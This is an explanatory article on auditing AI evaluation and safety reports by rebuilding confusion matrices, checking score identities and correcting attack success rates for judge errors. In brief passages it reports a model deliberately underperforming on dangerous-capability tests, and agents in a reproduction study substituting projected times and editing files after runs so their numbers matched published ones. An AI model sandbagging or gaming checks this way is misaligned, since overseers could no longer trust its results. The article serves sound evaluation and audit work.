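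Similar problems arise in AI evaluations. Suppose an evaluation records 57 successes on 60 prompts in one category and 36 on 40 in another. The pooled rate is 93%, but the average of the two category rates is 92.5%, which looks impossible for 100 prompts. A report could also reach 92.5% by excluding seven unreadable answers, since 86 out of 93 rounds to 92.5%, or by giving half marks for partly correct answers. A failed check on a bare rate therefore justifies only a conditional statement, such as "92.5% is impossible if the evaluation ran 100 prompts once each and counted every result as a success or a failure".

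Rounding matters most when a rate falls exactly halfway between two rounded values. For instance, 13 out of 1,040 is exactly 1.25%, which some software rounds to 1.3% and some to 1.2%. Brown and Heathers accept either result.

### Finding the sample size from an interval

A confidence interval gets narrower as the number of items grows, so a reader can often use it to work out a sample size that the report leaves out. Suppose a report gives an accuracy of 84.3%, plus or minus 5.1 percentage points. The usual formula for the half-width of a 95% interval is

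1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A rate of 84.3% with a confidence interval half-width of 5.1 points fits any sample size from 192 to 199. Within that range, only 166 out of 197 and 167 out of 198 give a rate that rounds to 84.3%.

Some reports use the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval instead. For a rate of zero in n attempts, the upper limit u of the 95% interval satisfies (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.025. If a report gives an attack success rate of zero and an upper limit of 3.6%, there were 100, 101 or 102 attempts. If it rounds the limit to 4%, there were between 81 and 103.

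Nonomiya and Nishida (2026), in *Small-study effects on the hierarchical summary ROC curve*, tried to recover patient counts from a published review of a test for blood clots in the leg. For each of 42 groups of patients, the review gave recall and specificity to two decimals with exact intervals, but no patient numbers. They searched every group size up to 4,000 for counts that gave the printed rate and both printed limits.

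More than one confusion matrix fitted 30 of the 42 groups, even though the search kept at most 12 candidates for each rate and so left out some of the larger ones. Nonomiya and Nishida ran their analysis once with the smallest matrix for each group and once with the largest they had kept, and reached the same conclusions. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the conclusions hold for every matrix that fits. It is still a sensible approach when a rate fits several matrices, because a reader who needs only a conclusion may not need the exact counts.

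To use this method, the reader needs to know which formula produced the interval. With repeated runs, the reader also needs to know whether the formula counts five answers to one question as five independent observations. If it does, the method recovers nk instead of n.

### Tables with missing cells

Some reports give only part of a matrix. In one study, software that detects bleeding in the brain flagged 122 of 620 head scans, 105 of them correctly. The study did not give the number of cases the software missed. Any number of the 498 unflagged scans could have shown bleeding, so recall could be anywhere from 17% (105 out of 603) to 100%.

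*Bayesian Inference for Incomplete 2 × 2 Diagnostic Tables* (Antonijevic, Sitalo and Vidakovic, 2026) uses this study as one of two motivating examples. In the other, doctors biopsied only patients whose first test was abnormal, so nobody knows how many cases that test missed. An AI evaluation would have the same gap if people reviewed only the conversations a monitor flagged.

The method starts from prior assumptions about the sizes of the two groups and about the test's recall and false positive rate, then weights each possible table by how well it fits the known counts. It was tested on a complete table from a breast MRI study of 182 women, with 71 true positives, 28 false positives, 3 false negatives and 80 true negatives. The unflagged women were hidden, and the method was used to estimate the size of each group. The ranges below are 95% intervals.

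| Information used | Women with cancer (true number 74) | Women without cancer (true number 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged women only | 76.6 (71 to 99) | 106.0 (40 to 295) |
| The same, with 182 as an upper limit for each group | 76.3 (71 to 97) | 80.4 (38 to 162) |
| Both groups together, adding up to 182 | 73.0 (71 to 93) | 109.0 (89 to 111) |

The last row is weak evidence for the method, despite looking impressive. The same model's estimate of the false positive rate has a mean of 0.089 and a median below 0.001. That can't be right, because there were 28 false positives in a group of about 109 women, a rate of 26%. The estimate is almost exactly what the prior alone gives (a mean of 0.091 and a median of 0.001), so the 28 false positives apparently had no effect on it. The prior for recall put most of its weight near 1, which favours tables with few missed cancers, and the MRI happened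 to miss only three in this study.

Antonijevic and colleagues say that results depend on the priors when so little is known. The method can show which tables are plausible under stated assumptions, but it cannot check whether the published counts are consistent, because it will produce an estimate from an incomplete table whether or not those counts are correct.

### Correct, incorrect and unanswered

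Some benchmarks report several rates for the same set of questions, and these can be checked against each other. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the rates for the three grades must add up to 1.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define two further scores. "Correct given attempted" is the share of attempted questions that the model got right. The F-score is the harmonic mean of that share and the overall share correct. If C is the share correct and A the share attempted, correct given attempted is C/A, and the F-score simplifies to

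F = 2C/(1 + A).

This is the ordinary F1 formula, with correct answers as true positives, attempted questions as flagged items and all questions as positives. A reader can use it to check every row of a results table. Three of the eight rows in the original paper are enough to show how.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted, printed | Correct given attempted, recomputed | F-score, printed | F-score, recomputed |
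|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 38.9 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |

The printed correct-given-attempted score of 38.0 for GPT-4o is impossible. It can't be lower than the share of all questions answered correctly, which is 38.2, because a model can't attempt more questions than there are. The F-score fits the recomputed value of 38.6, so 38.0 is probably a misprint. The other seven rows are consistent. Rounding explains the small difference for Claude 3 Opus. Its five printed figures fit only one set of counts: 1,015 correct, 1,598 incorrect and 1,713 not attempted.

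Even if a report leaves out the share of questions attempted, A, a reader can still check whether its F-score is consistent with the share answered correctly, C. A model attempts at least the questions it gets right, so A lies between C and 1, and the F-score must lie between C and 2C/(1 + C). If the model answers 40% of the questions correctly, for example, the F-score must be between 40% and 57.1%.

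The definitions are still in use. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, repeats them unchanged. *Cortex* (2026), on storing context in a model's parameters, keeps the three grades but treats incomplete answers differently. The original instructions count an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing as not attempted, but the grading prompt in *Cortex* lists "incomplete" among the reasons for marking an answer incorrect.

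The identities hold under either grading rule, so checking them can't reveal the change, even though it can affect the F-score. For example, a model that gets 40% correct and 40% incorrect and leaves 20% unattempted has an F-score of 44.4%. Regrading half of the unattempted answers as incorrect lowers it to 42.1%, although the model's answers are the same.

### Bias scores

BBQ tests for social bias with 58,492 multiple-choice questions. Half of its contexts are ambiguous. For example, a passage might mention a girl and a boy who stayed after a maths class, and the question asks who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown". In the disambiguated version, the passage says which of them is bad at maths.

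*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a bias score of 2 × (biased answers/answers other than "unknown") − 1. It runs from −1, if every such answer goes against the stereotype, to 1, if every one fits it. For ambiguous contexts, the paper multiplies this score by 1 − accuracy, since biased answers do more harm when they happen more often. The absolute value of the ambiguous score therefore can't exceed 1 − accuracy. If a model has 95% accuracy on ambiguous questions, its score must be between −5% and 5%, so a reported score of 8% would be an error.

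A reader can also use the accuracy and the bias score to calculate the share of each kind of wrong answer. In ambiguous contexts, every answer other than "unknown" is wrong, so the shares of biased and counter-stereotypical answers add up to 1 − accuracy. The score equals the biased share minus the counter-stereotypical share. With 95% accuracy and a score of 3%, the model gave biased answers to 4% of the questions and counter-stereotypical answers to 1%.

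Disambiguated contexts have a looser limit. The correct answer matches the stereotype in exactly half of these questions, so a model that makes no errors scores zero. Each error can add at most one biased answer, and when accuracy is above 50%, the size of the score can't exceed 2 × (1 − accuracy). At 97% accuracy, the limit is 6%.

*PakBBQ* (2025), an adaptation for Pakistan, uses the original formulas. *MASCRDM* (2026), on reducing compliance risks in training, multiplies the scores by 100, so a reader has to know the scale before applying the limit. To avoid dividing by zero, it also sets the number of answers other than "unknown" to 1 when there are none. A model that answered "unknown" to every disambiguated question would then have shown no bias but would score −100, the value for complete bias against the stereotype. Its accuracy on those questions would be zero, which should prompt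 a reader to check the formula.

### When the judge makes mistakes

An attack success rate is only as good as the judge that decides what counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a safety classifier or a language model. It is itself a yes/no classifier, with successful attacks as its positive class. If π is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false positive rate, the rate it reports should be about

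q = πr + (1 − π)f.

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (q − f)/(r − f).

If a judge flags a fraction q of all responses, wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless ones and catches a fraction r of harmful ones, the estimated true rate of harmful responses is (q − f)/(r − f). Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For any judge better than guessing, q must lie between f and r. Suppose a report gives an attack success rate of 3% and says that its judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless responses and catches 90% of harmful ones. The true rate would be (0.03 − 0.08)/(0.90 − 0.08), or about −6%, which is impossible. A judge with those error rates would flag about 8% of the responses even if no attack had worked.

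*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how far judges differ on the same responses. The researchers used a known attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of them labelled all 1,040 responses and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. They then applied eight automated judges, and for four they report how many successes the judge missed and how many it wrongly counted. A reader can rebuild those four judges' confusion matrices from these numbers.

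| Judge | Successes caught, of 48 | Other responses flagged, of 992 | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is within a percentage point of the human rate even though it misses 35 of the 48 successes, because its false alarms roughly offset the misses. A rate that matches the human rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge is accurate. The counts are consistent with the rest of the paper. For example, the two models' rates of 3.5% and 7.7% correspond to 18 and 40 flagged responses, which add up to the 58 in the table.

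For the HarmBench classifier, r is 27/48 and f is 6/992. The equation corrects the classifier's rate from 3.2% to 4.6%, which is the rate from the human labels. The corrected rate must match the human one because r and f were calculated from the same responses. The human labels are one person's judgment, and Wan and colleagues call them a reference rather than the truth.

### Sampling error

A negative true rate may be due to chance rather than a contradiction, because both the reported rate and the judge's error rates come from samples. If a judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless responses, it will flag three or fewer out of 100 about 4% of the time, but it will almost never flag 30 or fewer out of 1,000.

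The 8% false positive rate may be the less reliable number. If it comes from four mistakes on 50 harmless responses, its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2% to 19.2%. That range includes 2.5%, a rate that would remove the contradiction.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that accounts for both kinds of sampling error. In one of their cases, the judge has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and marks 30% of a very large test set as positive. They say that about 200 human-labelled examples would make the interval narrower than 0.1. By their formula, 100 examples of each label give a width of 0.13, and getting below 0.1 takes about 180 of each.

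Even that width understates the uncertainty. The reported rate equals the false positive rate in this case, so the corrected rate is zero, and the formula cuts off everything below zero. Truncation makes sense for estimation, since a success rate can't be negative, but it can hide the contradiction a reader is looking for. A corrected rate of −6% with a narrow interval suggests that something is wrong with the judge's error rates, but truncation would turn it into 0%, which looks like a good result.

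### Judges validated on other responses

If the contradiction is too large to be explained by sampling error, the most likely cause is that the judge's error rates were measured on a different set of responses. A judge's false positive rate depends on the kinds of harmless responses in the set. On Llama 3, OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 responses that humans had not labeled as successes, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

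The results for the HarmBench classifier show that error rates can differ even between two models facing the same attack. The counts below follow from the totals Wan and colleagues report.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes by human label | 22 of 520 (4.2%) | 26 of 520 (5.0%) |
| Flagged by the classifier | 23 of 520 (4.4%) | 10 of 520 (1.9%) |
| Classifier's recall | 17 of 22 (77%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |
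| Classifier's false positive rate | 6 of 498 (1.2%) | 0 of 494 (0%) |
| Rate corrected with the classifier's overall error rates | 6.9% | 2.4% |

The human labels show little difference between the models. The classifier makes Llama 2 look 2.5 percentage points more vulnerable, mainly because it misses fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. Correcting both models with the same overall error rates makes the comparison worse, widening the gap to 4.5 points.

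*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the general problem of correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors. The correction divides by r − f, where r is the judge's true positive rate and f is its false positive rate. This difference is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Because of the division, an error of one percentage point in f can shift the corrected rate by up to 1/(r − f) points.

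Fiedler tested judges that marked answers to biology exam questions. Here r is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. For one judge, r − f was 0.382 on answers from one model and 0.094 on answers from another. At 0.094, a one-point error can move the result by about 11 points. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

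Lee and colleagues defend the same correction because it stays valid when successes are more or less common in the test data than in the labelled data. Both papers are right about the case they describe. The correction remains valid when the share of successes changes, provided the judge's recall and false positive rate stay the same, but it fails if those rates change too.

Fiedler recommends measuring r − f separately for each model, with an interval, before trusting any correction. Another option, PPI++, starts from human labels on some of the tested model's own responses and uses the judge's verdicts on the rest to make the estimate more precise. It performed much better in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs new human labels for every model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same judge equation, and Fiedler cites work finding that PPI++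 is also more precise for yes/no verdicts.

### Many tries and one mistake

False positives inflate the reported success rate most when an attack gets many attempts, because evaluators commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. With a false positive rate of 8% and 25 independent attempts per request, an attack that never works would have a reported success rate of 1 − 0.92²⁵, or 88%. The judge equation still applies, but f has to be the false positive rate for the whole series of attempts, not for one response.

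*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects for the judge's false positives by multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. The rates of several attacks fall considerably. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which tries many variations of each prompt, has the lowest corrected rate.

That correction removes false successes but doesn't add the missed ones, so on its own it gives a rate that is too low. For the HarmBench classifier on the 1,040 responses, it would leave 27 successes, or 2.6%, compared with 4.6% according to the human labels. Precision also depends on prevalence, so a value measured on one attack may not apply to another. Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by following the paper's advice to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

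## How much of current AI safety reporting can be audited?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit that recomputes the counts behind a large set of AI safety or capability results, so it is unknown how often such results are internally inconsistent. The rates from defect prediction are not a reliable estimate because they come from a small convenience sample in another field.

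### Audits of other parts of the evidence

Researchers have audited AI evaluations for other problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of "capability misrepresentation", is about papers that test old models. Readers may learn little about what AI can do now from a paper that correctly reports GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. *Frontier Lag* proposes a reporting standard, VERSIO-AI, for model versions and elicitation methods, meaning the prompts, tools and settings testers use to get a model to perform well.

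It builds on two earlier projects. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and made eight recommendations for better design. None of the three projects reconstructs confusion-matrix counts from published scores. Someone could still misprint a result from a benchmark that follows all eight recommendations.

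*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that includes a small audit, acknowledges that the audit can show little. The audit has only ten cases, and the confidence interval for the correlation between capability and attack success includes both negative and positive values. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 before the usual test can distinguish it from zero.

The survey also warns that published results may be selective. Researchers who study attacks may report mainly the ones that work, while developers may emphasize the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran. A consistency check can't detect either kind of selection, because the published results may all be correct.

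Audits can also go wrong. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined audits that make small changes to test items to check whether a benchmark measures what it should. They ran one on five safety benchmarks and two models, and demonstrated five ways that implementation details hidden from readers can produce an audit's conclusion. None of their results counted as confirmed under their own six-point test of whether the evidence was good enough. They present this as a case study, so it doesn't show how often audits fail.

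Consistency checks are less prone to this problem because anyone can repeat the arithmetic from the printed figures. Readers also need to know the auditor's assumptions about class sizes, rounding and averaging, but the auditor can state these in a few lines.

### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Developers run these tests because a model might help someone make a weapon. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of excellent reporting. It was written because reports often give outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess published reports.

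*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard to find where developers could easily tell readers more and which criteria are hard to meet. All three reports predate the standard, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it.

A standard of this sort is mainly for readers who want to judge the quality of a test. A reader who wants to check the arithmetic needs less information, but it has to be exact. That reader needs to know that there were 198 questions and five runs, but not why the developer chose those questions.

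The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what companies disclose about their tests for dangerous capabilities, including their scope and details of the method. One entry on cyberattacks describes eight challenges that measure four skills, such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. The number of challenges is enough for a simple check of a reported success rate, which must be a multiple of 12.5% if the model tries each challenge once.

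Eight challenges are also few. If a model fails all of them, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval for its success rate is still 37%. This interval assumes the challenges are a random sample, but the testers picked them to cover particular skills.

Other reviewers focus more on what developers conclude from their results. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines eight reports by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It checks whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, the reader has to rely on the developer's judgment.

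A consistency check can show that a failure rate of 5% is possible, but someone still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's latest system card, Mowshowitz (2026) complains of being "gaslit" about one of its threat models, which is the sort of dispute that no reconstructed matrix could settle.

### Three percentages from a system card

An auditor measuring how much of a system card can be checked should choose the figures before opening it, since an auditor who chooses while reading will favour figures that look odd. The list might include the share of harmful prompts handled safely, the share of benign prompts refused, and the success rate of jailbreaks. For each figure, the auditor would note whether the card gives the number of items, the number of runs, the class sizes, the judge's error rates and a confidence interval.

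Anthropic's safety results for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, can illustrate why those notes matter. Suppose a reader has only the three percentages already quoted from those results.

| Result | Smallest sample that gives it | Outcome from the percentage alone |
|---|---|---|
| 94.67% of responses to harmful prompts did not facilitate the harm | 75 (71 out of 75) | Not checkable |
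| The model refused 0% of benign prompts | 1 | Not checkable |
| The model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of child-safety conversations | 19 (16 out of 19) | Not checkable |

Three figures from one card serve as an illustration, but they aren't enough to estimate how much of AI safety reporting can be checked. The outcomes of these checks would also change if the reader had the sample sizes.

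The first percentage could come from a sample of 75, 150, 169, 225 or many larger sizes, so its two decimals don't show how precise it is. The upper limit of the 95% interval for the true failure rate is 13% if Anthropic's figure came from 75 responses, but only about 6% if it came from 7,500.

If a reader knew the class sizes, they could use the first two percentages to complete the confusion matrix, but they would still need another score, such as F1, to test it.

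Some safety scores are designed to measure only one kind of error. The GPT-5.2 system card reports a score called "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A model that refused every request would score 100%, so readers also need a refusal rate for benign requests.

The prompts in that test come from cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. This selection also complicates comparisons, because a new model that fails just as often as the old one overall, but on different prompts, would score better on a set built from the old model's failures. Checking the counts wouldn't reveal the problem, since they would be genuine for both models.

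The same is true if a model performs badly on purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that recognizes a dangerous-capability test and gives wrong answers will get a low score that exactly matches its number of wrong answers.

### Errors that developers have corrected

Some developers add a change log to a system card when they revise it. The logs for three models from 2026 include these entries.

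| System card | Date of change | What the developer changed | How a reader could have found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 April | Removed a quotation that came from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Checking the original conversation |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 April | Updated findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of its report | Reading that report |
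| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June | Replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections | Comparing the figures with the data |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June | Changed the setting that gave Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort" | Comparing the results at each setting |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 11 June | Corrected a minor error in the description of a figure | Comparing the description with the figure |
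| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September | Clarified which alignment tests OpenAI built after training | Asking OpenAI |

Rebuilding the counts would probably not have revealed any of these, except possibly the description of the figure, if it contained a wrong number.

Naming the wrong model may be the most misleading of the errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable differs from Mythos in having strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. A refusal rate measured on one could therefore be quite wrong for the other. Recomputing the confusion matrix would not reveal the mistake, because a chart's numbers remain consistent with each other when the model name is wrong.

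Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card one day after publication and the Fable 5 card after two days. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after six days. The update also added a caution that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Ranking developers by the length of their change logs would penalize the ones that admit errors. A log is more useful than a new date alone. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index shows that the card for Gemini 4 Argon changed on 13 October 2026 but doesn't list what changed, so a reader who had quoted the earlier version would have to compare the two.

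The best-known numerical error of this kind was in OpenAI's presentation introducing GPT-5 in August 2025, which showed a bar chart of how often models deceived users in coding tasks. GPT-5 was labeled 50.0% and o3, an older model, was labeled 47.4%, yet GPT-5 had the shorter bar. OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%.

A reader could spot this error without any counts, because the larger number had the smaller bar. Rebuilding the counts would not have helped, since any even number of tasks can give a rate of 50.0%. Comparing the slide with the announcement was the surest check, and it showed that the error made OpenAI's new model look much worse than it was. Developers often publish the same result in a presentation, an announcement and a system card, so comparing them all is a good first check.

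### What a checkable report contains

A developer can make a result checkable in very little space. The following example is invented and describes a test of jailbreaks.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Items | 600 harmful prompts, no benign ones |
| Runs | 3 per prompt, or 1,800 responses |
| Exclusions | 12 responses that the judge could not read |
| Positive class | Responses that give harmful help |
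| Raw counts | 30, 31 and 32 positives in the three runs |
| Averaging | Pooled over all readable responses |
| Judge's errors | On 200 responses labelled by people, the judge caught 36 of 40 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 4 of 160 harmless ones |

The three runs contain 93 positives among 1,788 readable responses, so the attack success rate is 5.2%. If all 12 unreadable responses were harmful, the rate would be 105 out of 1,800, or 5.8%. The exclusions therefore make little difference here, but a reader can only know that if the report states how many responses were excluded.

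The report might also give the number of prompts that produced harmful help at least once. That number must be at least 32, because one run had 32 positives on different prompts. It can be at most 93, which is the count if no prompt produced harmful help more than once. Any rate below 5.3% or above 15.5% of the 600 prompts would therefore be an error.

The judge's errors matter more than the exclusions. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers the success rate from 5.2% to about 3.1%. But the judge's false positive rate is estimated from only 4 mistakes on 160 responses, with an exact 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.3%. At the upper end, false positives alone could account for all 93 positives. A developer that reported only the 5.2% would hide the uncertainty in the judge's false positive rate, which is the weakest part of the evidence.

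Excluding tasks can greatly affect comparisons between companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, but it left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they didn't run properly on its systems. On all 500, GPT-5's score could have been from about 71% to 76%, depending on how many of those 23 it solved. Readers can work out this range because OpenAI disclosed how many tasks it excluded.

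The same 74.9% figure shows why reports should include the number of runs. A single run on 477 tasks cannot give 74.9%, because 357 successes give 74.8% and 358 give 75.1%. An average over two runs can, so a reader who assumed one run would report an error where there may be none.

Baygin and colleagues end their tutorial with a checklist of 13 items to report. They also stress the unit of evaluation. In one of their examples, a classifier labels 7 of 10 participants correctly, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.348 to 0.933. More measurements from the same 10 people would not increase the number of people sampled. Likewise, 1,000 responses from a model, 100 to each of 10 prompts, give little evidence of how it would handle an eleventh prompt. A report should give both the number of prompts and the number of responses.

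Language models also change while their names stay the same. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends an evaluation manifest, a versioned record that accompanies the results. It would list the access date, exact model version, text-generation settings, and any known safety filters. It would also record whether anyone had repeated the result after the provider updated the model. Without the manifest, a second team that gets a different rate can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or tested a different system.

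*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) shows why even raw counts need a description. The researchers could not at first reproduce one of their own figures, a drop from 18 out of 59 to 0 out of 58. They later found that the figure was exactly right for a subset of matched cases. The final version labels that subset and prints the overall rate beside it.

If the paper had reported only a drop from 30.5% to 0%, readers would not have known that the two groups differed in size, or been able to work out that zero cases out of 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.2%.

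### Should developers publish the result for every item?

Counts let a reader check a score. A log of every item's result also lets a reader average the results in different ways, look for duplicates, and compare two models on the same prompts.

Suppose an older model fails on 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts and a newer one fails on 40. If the newer model's 40 failures are all among the older one's 50, it fixed ten failures and introduced none. McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts where the two models differ, gives a p-value of 0.002. If the two models have no failures in common, the newer one fixed 50 failures and introduced 40, and the p-value is about 0.34. Only the first case is good evidence of an improvement, even though the totals are the same in both.

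Developers have reasons to keep test material private. Published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the test. Prompts and responses about weapons could also help someone do harm. These concerns apply much more to some parts of a log than to others.

| What the developer publishes | What a reader can do with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
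| Counts for each test | Recompute the scores | Very little space |
| A code number, category, run and verdict for each item | Recompute any average and compare models item by item | May reveal where safeguards are weak |
| Prompts and full responses | Judge whether the verdicts are right | Leaks test items and possibly hazardous content |

Neither concern is a good reason to withhold counts, because a count such as "93 out of 1,788" is of no use for training a model or making a weapon.

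Logs with code numbers are a reasonable next step for private test sets if the categories are broad. They are riskier for public test sets, because an attacker could look up the prompts that worked. A developer could delay publishing such a log until it has fixed the failures, or release it only to outside auditors.

Readers can't check the judge's verdicts without the full responses. A developer that withholds the responses could have outside experts label a random sample of them under confidentiality and publish the judge's errors on that sample. The public would have to trust the experts, but would no longer depend on the developer alone.

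### Can language models do the auditing?

An auditor who works slowly will usually be checking a model that its developer has already replaced. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra. Language models could find the figures in these long documents much faster than people, and an ordinary program could then do the arithmetic.

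*ReproBridge* (2026) provides evidence on language models as auditors, though on a different task. In its experiments, AI agents tried to reproduce results from machine learning papers. If an agent's number matched the published one, a second AI system, either Codex or Claude, inspected the work and could reject it as invalid.

Those inspections matter because an agent can get the right number by an invalid method. In one case, agents were supposed to measure how long a stage of training took. They replaced the measured times with projections for the full data set, changing 32.5 seconds to 206, and edited files after the program had finished. A check that only compared the reported number with the published one would have accepted the result.

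The two AI auditors rejected different numbers of results, so they produced different success rates. With both auditors, every model did better when given research materials prepared for reproduction. An AI auditor may therefore be good enough to compare two methods even if the success rates it produces are unreliable.

Two people also checked 818 of the outcomes, covering 409 tasks under two conditions. The AI auditors' detection was imperfect. The 818 outcomes come from only eight papers, so they give limited information about how well the auditors would do on other papers.

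The success rate is the number of matching results minus the number the auditors rejected, divided by the 1,029 tasks. An auditor can lower the rate by rejecting good work or leave it too high by missing bad work, but it never reconsiders results that failed to match. The paper lists the matches and rejections for each model, so readers can recompute every success rate. An audit of system cards would need the same kind of reporting.

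In the honesty study, language models checked the researchers' analysis. The first check found that an early analysis was wrong. The second reproduced all the main numbers exactly but found that a program for reading the models' responses covered less than the researchers had thought. So the numbers could be reproduced even though the program behind them was faulty. Both checks used models from the same family, which may miss the same errors.

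*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* distinguishes three levels of checking. Recomputation runs the original scripts on the released data, reproduction uses an independent program, and replication collects new data. An auditor can rebuild a confusion matrix from published scores without the scripts or the data, but this proves less than recomputation.

If language models extract the figures for an audit, their misreadings could cause more false alarms than there are real inconsistencies. In an audit of 1,000 results with four figures each, a model that misreads 1% of figures would misread at least one figure in about 4% of the results. If 50 results were truly inconsistent and nine in ten misreadings made a correct result fail, the audit would flag about 34 correct results along with the 50 inconsistent ones. If only 10 were truly inconsistent, it would flag about 35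 correct results, so most of the flagged results would be correct.

Low prevalence again reduces precision, but the remedy takes little work. A person can compare the extracted figures with the original page for only the 45 to 84 flagged results, instead of all 1,000. This removes false alarms caused by misreading, but not those caused by a wrong assumption about the test set. It also misses real errors that a misreading hid, so the auditor should check a random sample of the results that passed.
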